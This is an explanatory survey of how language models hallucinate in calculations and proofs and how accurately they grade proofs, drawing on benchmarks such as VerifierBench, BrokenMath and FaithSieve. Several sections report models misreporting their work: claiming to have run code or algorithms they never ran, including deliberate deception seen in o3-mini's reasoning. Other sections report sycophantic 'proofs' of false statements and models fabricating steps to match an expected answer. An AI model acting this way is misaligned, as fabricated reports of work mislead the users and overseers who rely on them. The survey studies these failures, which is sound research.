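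Gemini 4 Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, must get about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but on the questions it doesn't get right, it is far more likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

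News reports have confused the denominators of hallucination rates. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but gives the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. With the correct denominator, the model got about 40% of all questions wrong, which agrees with its reported net score of 13. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a figure that fits Gemini 4 Argon's entry on the company's own page.

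A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but its accuracy and net score would also be zero. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models now gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the total weight and avoiding hallucination another 5%, so in at least one widely used ranking, a wrong guess now lowers a model's score more than answering "I don't know" does.

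## What do hallucinations look like in calculations, derivations and proofs?

A flatly stated line in a calculation, derivation or proof is a hallucination if it does not follow from the problem statement, the earlier lines and established mathematics, even if a careless person could have written it too. By this definition, a model hallucinates when it writes 7 × 8 = 54. The term may seem odd here, since a teacher would call the same line from a student a mistake, and Simon Willison's complaint that people use "hallucination" for any mistake seems to apply. The term still fits because the model states as fact something that arithmetic does not support.

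Most wrong steps in technical work count as hallucinations. The exceptions include correctly applying a method that can't solve the problem, and giving an incomplete proof while stating what is missing, such as the case n = 2.

The number of hallucinations counted depends heavily on the definition. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination to include logically inconsistent output as well as false and unsupported claims. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. A definition that covered only invented facts might have excluded most of these.

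### Six kinds of faulty step

In an early attempt at classification, Li, Luo and Du (2024) divided hallucinations in mathematical reasoning into six types. Their paper, *FG-PRM*, describes a program that checks solutions step by step.

| Type | What is wrong with the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | It contradicts the problem | The user gave away 2 of 5 apples, and the model writes that the user gave away 3 |
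| Logical inconsistency | It contradicts an earlier step | The model writes that a week has 7 days, then multiplies 24 hours by 6 |
| Instruction inconsistency | It ignores an instruction | The user asks for 25 ÷ 100 as a fraction, and the model answers 0.25 |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic is wrong | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | It contradicts an established fact | "1 is a prime number" |
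| Fabrication | Nothing exists to check it against | The model cites a lemma that nobody has ever stated |

Li and colleagues illustrate factual inconsistency with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and fabrication with a population figure for Atlantis. The table gives mathematical equivalents of these examples.

If "hallucination" means only false or invented facts, then only these two types qualify and the other four are plain errors. A broader definition, any unsupported claim presented as fact, covers five of the six. The exception is the answer 0.25, which is correct but in the wrong format.

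Li and colleagues classify calculation errors as extrinsic because a calculator or other outside tool can detect them. This fits poorly with the older meaning of the term, since the numbers in the question and the rules of arithmetic are enough to show that 2 × (4 + 3) is 14.

They trained six small detectors, one for each type of error, on solutions into which another model had inserted errors. They then used the detectors to choose the best of 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems. The choice was right 57–58% of the time, compared with 53% for detectors trained only on "right" and "wrong" labels and 48% for taking the most common answer. The models are now long out of date, but sorting errors by type is still useful because different errors need different checks, and a calculator that catches bad arithmetic won't detect an invented lemma.

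### Errors that disappear when the question stands alone

A false statement in the middle of a solution does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested this with 2,500 problems and two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the small model's final answer was wrong, a much larger Qwen model located the faulty step and classified it as either conflicting with the context or stating a false fact. The larger model rewrote each false fact as a standalone question, which the researchers put to the small model without the surrounding solution.

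The small model then answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases. Hu and colleagues call these errors context-sensitive factual hallucinations and conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model. The result resembles the "snowballing" experiment, in which models justified an answer with false claims that they later rejected.

The 70% figure alone does not prove that the context caused the errors. Suppose a model states a fact correctly 70% of the time, whatever comes before it. If researchers collect the cases where it was wrong and ask again, it will be right in about 70% of them just from having another try. A fairer comparison would also rerun the original step many times with the context left in. The rewritten question may also be easier, since it draws attention to the one fact that matters. Hu and colleagues report that additional experiments with contextual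 data support their interpretation.

Their remedy compares each step with the model's other attempts at the same problem and gives more credit in training to steps on which the attempts agree. They report a gain of 1.8% over the baseline. Both Qwen models have only about four billion parameters, so the 70% may not hold for leading models. Even so, the experiment gives a practical reason to check a doubtful step separately from the solution that contains it.

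### Invented theorems and citations

Proofs often rely on theorems that they cite without proving. A model may cite a theorem that does not exist, or a real one that does not state what the proof requires. Researchers can expose many invented references by looking up their titles, so these are one of the few kinds of hallucination they can count on a large scale.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, removed entries that were not academic references, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar.

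Some genuine references always fail such a search because their titles are garbled or their sources are obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 as the normal rate and attributed the later excess to language models, without labelling any single reference as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

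The excess over the baseline was larger in fields and in individual papers whose abstracts showed more signs of machine-assisted writing. That is hard to explain by other causes, such as a growing habit of citing reports that the databases do not list. The invented references were also spread thinly over many papers, as one would expect if authors accepted a few bad suggestions among good ones. Real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications on average than the researchers in comparable real references, which is consistent with a model that produces likely names. Journals caught few of the errors. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of them remained in the published version.

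Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because they counted only titles that do not exist. The count misses a case that is more awkward for mathematicians, in which a model cites a real textbook for a lemma that the textbook does not contain. Searching for the title won't reveal this error, so someone has to check the book itself.

The newest models invent far fewer references than older ones. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a blog post of the same name about the study, describes the rate for the leading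 models as at or near zero.

This does not contradict the audit, whose data end in August 2025. The audit's percentages cover all references, including those that people found themselves, whereas the 55% is a share of what one model produced. Papers written with older tools also stay in the literature. Queen and Zou repeated tests of 50 published findings on 20 models. They class invented software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects as problems that have weakened but not disappeared, and a specialised lemma is closer to these than to a well-known article.

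### Conditions that the problem never granted

A model can misapply a theorem by assuming a condition that the problem does not give. For example, a continuous function on the closed interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 has a maximum, but on the open interval 0 < x < 1 it may not. On the open interval, the values of f(x) = x get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. A solution that begins "let M be the maximum of f" on the open interval assumes without justification that M exists.

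*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from university mathematics. In one, a model assumes that a subspace has finite dimension, although the problem doesn't state this. In another, a model replaces the condition |x| > M with x > M, so its proof omits the case where x goes to −∞. In a third, a model asserts that a series converges uniformly without showing that the conditions for uniform convergence hold.

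Such errors are easy to miss because the added condition looks routine and every later line may follow from it correctly. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the model that assumed there were 18 numbers on the blackboard made the same error in a school-level problem. If a proof instead states the extra assumption, as in "Assume in addition that the subspace has finite dimension", it openly proves a weaker theorem, and a reader can decide whether that is enough.

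### Computations that never took place

A solution may report that a program confirmed a formula for every n up to 10,000. The grounds for that report are the record of what the model did. If the record shows that no program ran, the report is a hallucination, even if the formula holds for all those values.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Chowdhury and colleagues searched for prompts that make open-weight models behave in unexpected ways. They found prompts that lead Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it ran code when it did not. They found none that made the model lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000.

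The paper's second test trained the model on 500 examples of each behaviour while limiting how much the training could change it. At the 5% setting, a score for how far the behaviour had emerged reached 0.64 for the false reports and 0.00 for the other two. A small change seems to be enough to make the model report work it has not done. But a search for bad prompts does not show how often ordinary users encounter the problem, and before this training the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for false reports on the test prompts.

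Hallucination is especially hard to distinguish from lying when a model reports work it did not do. Halstead and Westover document cases in which a model claims to have carried out a request that is beyond its abilities. In their example, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, a piece of code and asked for the result, insisting that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They note that when a model does not write out its reasoning, one often cannot tell whether such a claim comes from hallucination, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception. In o3-mini's reasoning, they frequently found what they describe as intentional deception.

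If a model acknowledges in its reasoning that it has not run the algorithm but claims in its answer that it has, the claim is better described as a lie than as a hallucination. The distinction matters little for checking the work, because the record of the model's actions shows that the claim is false either way.

### Proofs of false statements

A user who asks for a proof usually believes the statement, but it may be false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested whether models notice when it is. The problems came from mathematics competitions held in 2025, and most were too recent to be in the tested models' training data. GPT-5-mini changed each problem into a plausible but false statement. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then revised these statements and discarded the weak ones, leaving 504.

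One of the original problems, from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, is to prove that a polynomial meeting certain conditions has a nonreal root. The altered version is to prove that all its roots are real. In the simplest case, the conditions describe a quadratic with a nonzero constant term, no repeated root, and no real factor a₁x + a₀ in which both coefficients are nonzero. The polynomial x² + 1 satisfies them, since it has no real linear factors, and its roots are i and −i. This short counterexample shows that the altered statement is false.

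A false statement has no valid proof, so any apparent proof of one must contain an unsupported step, and a judge can reject the proof without finding that step. Petrov and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify each reply three times by whether the tested model had tried to prove the false statement, then took the majority label. The majority label matched human labels in 95% of 250 replies.

GPT-5 produced a proof of the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate among ten models. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.6% for o4-mini and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that a model uncritically accepts what a user asserts.

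Difficulty was part of the cause, but its effect varied by model. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 42.4% and 43.2%. Mathematical skill alone does not make a model question what it has been asked to prove. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved about as many of the original problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro but accepted nearly twice as many false statements.

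The statements in competition problems that begin "prove that" are almost always true, so there was some reason for the models to treat these statements as true and try hard to find a proof. That doesn't justify presenting an invalid step as valid when the attempt fails. Changes to the prompt and extra training reduced the rate substantially, but neither brought it to zero.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models probably have lower rates. Queen and Zou retested 11 findings about sycophancy and deception in 2026, and six had largely disappeared in newer models.

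### Right answers from wrong steps

A correct final answer can hide a hallucination. Li and colleagues show a solution to a problem about a rectangular solid whose edges are prime numbers and whose volume is 385. The edges must be 5, 7 and 11, so the surface area is

2(5 × 7) + 2(7 × 11) + 2(5 × 11) = 70 + 154 + 110 = 334

The model wrote 74 instead of 70 and got a total of 338. It then rewrote the sum as 14 × 11 + 22 × 11 + 10 × 11, which is 506. It gave the surface area as 334, which is correct but doesn't follow from either line. The model may have reproduced the answer from its training data, since the problem comes from a public collection, or the written steps may not reflect how it arrived at the number.

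A grader who checked only the final answer would have given full credit. Li and colleagues present the example as a success for their detector, which flagged the false simplification. But the detector missed the arithmetic error one step earlier. It gave the line containing 74 a score of 0.87, and a low score is what signals a hallucination.

Invalid proofs of true theorems are harder to catch, because there is no wrong number to notice. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a model tried to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The model showed that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere and must therefore be a circle, then concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. An expert marked this last step as a fatal error, because the model had not shown that a shortest curve exists.

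The gap matters because the same form of argument would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. If n is any whole number greater than 1, then n² is larger than n, so n is not the largest. That leaves only 1, which would have to be the largest whole number if one existed, but none does. People make this error too, and Jakob Steiner's famous nineteenth-century arguments about the circle had the same gap. The model hallucinated by claiming to have proved its conclusion, even though the conclusion is true.

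### How a strong model fails on advanced proofs

Kong and colleagues also tested models on university mathematics with ProverBench, their July 2026 set of 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Every problem requires a full proof. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the harder ones. They sorted its 94 failures by type, along with those of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker open model.

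| Error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges whether the statement is true, or what to prove | 27 | 36 |
| Misreads the problem | 14 | 12 |
| Assumes a condition without warrant | 10 | 16 |
| Misapplies a theorem | 2 | 1 |
| Leaps to a conclusion | 13 | 41 |
| Argues in a circle | 4 | 11 |
| States a false mathematical fact | 8 | 18 |
| Miscalculates | 1 | 11 |
| Leaves the argument incomplete | 1 | 10 |
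| Refers to the wrong earlier step | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 94 | 177 |

GPT-5.5 most often failed by misjudging the statement itself, and only one of its failures was a miscalculation. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a model declares a true proposition false and tries to construct a counterexample, although the proposition follows from a standard theorem. This is the reverse of the error in *BrokenMath*, so training a model to doubt what it is asked to prove could lead it to reject more true statements. The weaker model more often chose a reasonable approach and then asserted an intermediate result without proving it, typically with a word such as "clearly".

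These scores depend on an automatic grader. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. In a test on 94 proofs held back from its training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. If v is the true share of valid proofs and the same rates apply, the share that the grader accepts is

0.794v + 0.150(1 − v)

An accepted share of 64.5% then corresponds to a v of about 77%, and 48.9% to about 53%. More than a third of GPT-5.5's 94 failures would be valid proofs that the grader rejected. The correction is probably too large, because Kong and colleagues chose test proofs that are hard to judge. Still, the scores may understate what GPT-5.5 could do, and the table may list some errors that the proofs did not contain.

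Models have also improved since July, and can now prove results far beyond a qualifying exam. In October 2026, OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 research problems it was given. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The manuscripts do not provide a hallucination rate to compare with the ProverBench scores, because they omit what the model wrote about the problems on which it made no progress.

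## How often do models grade technical reasoning correctly, and for the right reasons?

On hard university proofs, the best models tested in July 2026 accepted nearly four in five valid proofs and rejected nearly three in four invalid ones. However, they gave wrong or incomplete reasons for many of their correct rejections. On school-competition problems, strong models agree with human graders about as often as the humans agree with each other.

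Benchmark builders use model graders because experts are slow and expensive. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) has 300 research-level tasks in theoretical computer science, and its automated verifier accepted GPT 5.6 Pro's proofs for 204 of them. Universities have tried model graders on coursework. Models now review research papers too, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues write in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) that AI peer review reached production scale in 2026.

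Developers also use graders to supply rewards in training and to pick the best of several attempts. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) compared ways of picking the best of 16 proofs of each problem. The proofs chosen by a simple yes-or-no grader averaged 2.48 points out of 7. Those chosen by a grader with a reference solution and a marking scheme averaged 4.14, and those chosen using human experts' scores averaged 4.62.

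### Four reports on one flawed proof

Here is a short proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

> Suppose that 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². Adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to both sides gives 1 + 3 + … + (2k + 1) = k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². The formula therefore holds for every n.

A proof by induction needs a base case, which shows that the formula holds for n = 1, and a step, which shows that if it holds for one number it holds for the next. This proof has only the step. The missing check is trivial, since 1 = 1², but without it the proof doesn't establish the formula. The same step works for the false formula n² + 5, because adding 2k + 1 to k² + 5 gives (k + 1)² + 5.

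Suppose four graders read the proof and write these reports.

| Report | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| "Invalid. The proof never checks n = 1." | Right | Right |
| "Invalid. k² + 2k + 1 is not equal to (k + 1)²." | Right | Invented error, and the real one is missing |
| "Valid. The author checks n = 1, and the step is correct." | Wrong | False claim about the proof, so an unfounded acceptance |
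| "Valid." | Wrong | None |

A score based only on verdicts gives full marks both to the rejection that identifies the real gap and to the one that complains about correct algebra. A student who received the complaint about the algebra would look for a mistake in a correct line and leave the gap unfixed. Using the score as a training reward would reinforce the false complaint as strongly as the accurate one.

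The bare "Valid" is a missed error, because the grader did not report the proof's flaw. It is also a hallucination under the rule of Liu and colleagues, which requires only one false claim, since "this proof is valid" is false. A definition that covers only invented details would exclude it, because the grader said nothing about any particular line. Below, a bare acceptance of flawed work counts as a missed error, and "unfounded acceptance" requires a false reason, such as the claimed check of n = 1 that never took place.

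### Measuring a grader's verdicts

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs it rejects. Overall accuracy can hide a low TPR or a low TNR. If 64% of the proofs in a test are invalid, a grader that rejects everything is right 64% of the time, even though its TPR is zero.

Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates, gives that grader 50%. Balanced F1 is harsher on lopsided graders because it uses the harmonic mean:

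balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A grader that rejects everything has a balanced F1 of zero. A grader that accepts 95% of valid proofs and rejects 35% of invalid ones has a balanced accuracy of 65% but a balanced F1 of 51%. If both rates were 65%, both measures would be 65%.

Papers use the term "false positive" differently. Kong and colleagues use it for an invalid proof that the grader accepts. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, call the same mistake a false negative. It is safer to ask what the grader accepted and what it rejected.

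### VerifierBench

VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues published together with ProverBench in July 2026, contains 888 model-written proofs of university-level statements. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end, explained what was wrong with it, and marked the first fatal error, meaning one that breaks the whole argument. They also marked smaller, repairable errors that came before it.

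The model under test sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution, and writes an assessment with a list of errors. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compares the assessment with the expert's notes. A wrong verdict scores 0. A correct rejection scores 1 if it finds every error that matters and adds no serious false ones, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds minor false ones, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error or relies heavily on false ones.

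The first three columns of figures in the table are based only on verdicts, and the last two are based on both verdicts and reasons. All figures are percentages, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Invalid proofs rejected, reasons scored | Balanced F1, reasons scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
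| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
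| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

Most of the models were too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof but also more than 60% of the invalid ones. Scoring the models' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered the true negative rate from 57.5 to 45.2 on average, and balanced F1 by 9.0 points.

The drop of 12.3 points probably understates the problem, because the partial credit is generous. A grader that rejected the induction proof over the imaginary algebra slip would still score 0.5. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting earned 55.1 points from a rejection rate of 73.3%, or about 0.75 per correct rejection. That average could mean that it always found the fatal error but was careless about details, or that half of its correct rejections were perfect and the other half missed the fatal error.

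Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.92 per correct rejection, so at most about 15% of those rejections can have fallen into the lowest band. It rejected far fewer proofs than GPT-5.5, but its reasons for rejecting them usually matched the expert's.

VerifierBench gives a model full marks for correctly accepting a proof, without checking the model's reasons. Its scores therefore cannot measure how often a model accepts a valid proof because it misread the proof.

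GPT-OSS-120B judged the reports, and its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. It was one of the worst graders in the table, but judging a report meant comparing it with an expert's notes, which is much easier than finding the error.

VerifierBench is harder than everyday grading in two ways. Kong and colleagues kept proofs that a model had judged inconsistently across repeated attempts, and removed those that were trivial to judge. Their scoring instructions also count a proof as correct only if the expert found no errors, not even repairable ones. A grader can therefore be marked wrong for accepting a sound proof with a slip in its notation. The table also leaves out current models, which probably do better.

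Scoring a grader's reasons may also help when training it. Kong and colleagues tested two simpler versions of their ProverBench grader on the same 94 held-back proofs. The version rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, while the version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% and accepted about as many valid ones. The test was small, so this difference amounts to a few proofs.

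Reward models, which choose the better of two answers during training, can also give right verdicts with poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the reasons models give for their choices with the reasons people give. OpenAI's o3-mini chose about as accurately as another model, but its reasons matched people's almost 50% less well. Even the most advanced models scored only around 0.4 for agreement with human reasons. However, people can prefer an answer for several good reasons, so a mismatch between a model's reasons and theirs is weaker evidence that the model made up its reasons than a false claim about line 4 of a proof would be.

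### Which proofs the graders got wrong

Kong and colleagues classified the wrong verdicts given by GPT-5.5 at its highest setting and by Intern-S2. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it might reject a sound argument about stability for using a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs. It was too strict about 12, and in the other five it accepted only one of two equivalent formulations, such as open intervals where the proof used closed ones.

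The two models also accepted many invalid proofs. The table classifies these by the error that the grader missed.

| Missed error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leap to a conclusion | 51 | 100 |
| Miscalculation | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misreading of the problem | 11 | 33 |
| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical fact | 5 | 14 |
| Circular argument | 3 | 6 |
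| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejects or accepts a proof, the mistake is usually about how much the proof may leave out. It rejected 94 valid proofs, mostly because they omitted routine steps or made harmless choices of notation and wording, and it accepted 65 invalid proofs that jumped to a conclusion or stopped before reaching one. Making the grader stricter or more lenient overall would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, so the grader needs to distinguish omissions that matter from those that don't.

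A grader can be too strict in rejecting a proof without inventing an error. For example, it may correctly note that the author does not derive an approximation, but then claim without support that this omission makes the proof invalid.

Kong and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.5 rarely makes certain errors itself but overlooks them in other models' proofs. For example, it almost never miscalculated in its own ProverBench proofs, but as a grader it passed 15 proofs with a miscalculation. The comparison would mean more if they had also reported how many miscalculations GPT-5.5 caught.

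### Higher scores on competition problems

An earlier test had much more favourable results. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, most of them former olympiad contestants, marked over 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On 292 of these proofs, GPT-5's verdict matched the human one 89.3% of the time, and the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts matched it 90.8% of the time. Two humans grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

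If two equally careful judges make independent mistakes and agree on 90.4% of proofs, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Some of GPT-5's disagreements with the human must then be the human's mistakes. Correcting for these under the same assumption puts GPT-5's accuracy at about 94%, close to the humans' 95%. GPT-4.1 did worse, scoring 61.4%. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, because only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

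The difference from VerifierBench comes partly from the material. About 84% of the problems in the Open Proof Corpus are at high-school level, and the judges' guidelines allowed a correct proof to contain minor omissions. Such differences can change a model's score substantially. Naik and colleagues measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy at 87.7% on three sets of olympiad proofs, even with little reasoning, while the average of its two rates on VerifierBench is 71.5%.

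A grader's score depends on its prompt as well as the model. Naik and colleagues gave each model three grading prompts. One that demanded a strict step-by-step check cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

Assigning partial credit is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 48 altered solutions marks out of 7. Their two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the human marks.

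### Finding the first wrong step

A grader has to find where a solution goes wrong to reject it for the right reason. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this ability separately from judging whether a solution is correct. Every solution in their test contained a mistake, and the models only had to identify the first wrong step.

GPT-4o identified the step with the error in 54% of 1,002 solutions to primary-school word problems, and in 64% when it was also given the correct solution. On 2,077 solutions to harder competition problems, the correct solution raised its score from 39% to 44%. Random guessing would have scored 18% on the first set and 10% on the second, so "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong. Still, a teacher with the correct solutions should do much better than 64% on the primary-school problems.

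Grading is difficult partly because a correct solution may use a different method from the reference solution. In one example, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference solution takes three and uses no x. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model correct the student's solution while keeping its method, then compare the corrected version with the original. On the harder problems, this raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 40% to 48%.

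The same method made Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised in mathematics, much worse. On the word problems it scored 45% without help, 30% with the correct solution and 19% with its own rewritten version. In one rewrite it left the student's first error in place, then added false deductions and several contradictory values of x so that the final answer matched the reference. It could do the relevant step correctly when solving the problem alone. The model then marked the student against this hallucinated solution.

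These models all date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones are better, but still often name the wrong step. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, all written by GPT-4o. A judgement counted as exact if the model accepted a valid proof or named the first wrong step of an invalid one.

| Model | Olympiad: right verdict | Olympiad: exact | University: right verdict | University: exact |
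|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

The verdict score is higher than the exact score only because the model rejected some invalid proofs but pointed to the wrong place. For GPT-5.4 on the olympiad proofs, the gap is 16 points, so nearly one in five of its right verdicts came with the wrong location. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher verdict score than GPT-5.4 on these proofs but a slightly lower exact score.

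A grader that picks the wrong location may have found a real error later in the proof rather than invented one. Experts also disagree about where an argument first fails. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. A model can't be expected to match a single expert's choice of step every time, so scores that require the exact step probably make models look somewhat worse than they are.

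### Are better provers better graders?

Kong and colleagues tested whether models that can prove difficult theorems are also good at grading proofs, which seems easier. Each model tried to prove 31 statements from doctoral qualifying exams and graded 91 existing proofs of them.

They compared the models' rankings on the two tasks using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Skill at proving correlated weakly with balanced F1 for grading (0.214), much more strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.784), and negatively with accepting valid ones (−0.492).

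The comparison covers only eleven entries, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different settings. With so few entries, the correlations of 0.214 and −0.492 could easily arise by chance, but 0.784 is unlikely to. Better provers seem to catch more bad proofs. They may also reject more good ones, which would explain why their overall grading is no better. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was the best prover, with 62% of its proofs judged valid, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it graded. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 36% of its own attempts and had the highest balanced F1 for grading, 68%.

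Other studies also find that skill at solving problems is only loosely related to skill at grading. Srivatsa and colleagues found that whether a model could solve a problem barely predicted whether it would find the error in someone else's solution. In Naik and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen3.5-35B reached a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, about 11 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight graders match frontier models on pass/fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost. But these scores only measure verdicts, and the VerifierBench table suggests that a grader's reasons can be much worse than its verdicts.

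Models seem particularly bad at grading their own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models grade proofs by all four, and three were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3 was right about 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of the others'. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) describes the same pattern. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so asking it again rarely produced a different verdict. Critiques by a different model separated correct from incorrect proofs well. However, an automated verifier decided which proofs were correct, so the pattern partly depends on that verifier's judgement.

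One plausible explanation is that whatever leads a model to write a bad step also leads it to accept that step when grading. If so, a different model makes a better grader even if it is no stronger.

### Physics: checking the argument or the answer

In physics, a grader often has the correct final answer to compare with the solution. Yeadon and colleagues studied how much of a grader's apparent skill comes from that comparison. They collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 very hard physics questions. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

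Eight models, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then looked for errors. Without the correct answer, they averaged 64% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they were given the correct answer, the average rose to 80%, although the prompt warned them that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

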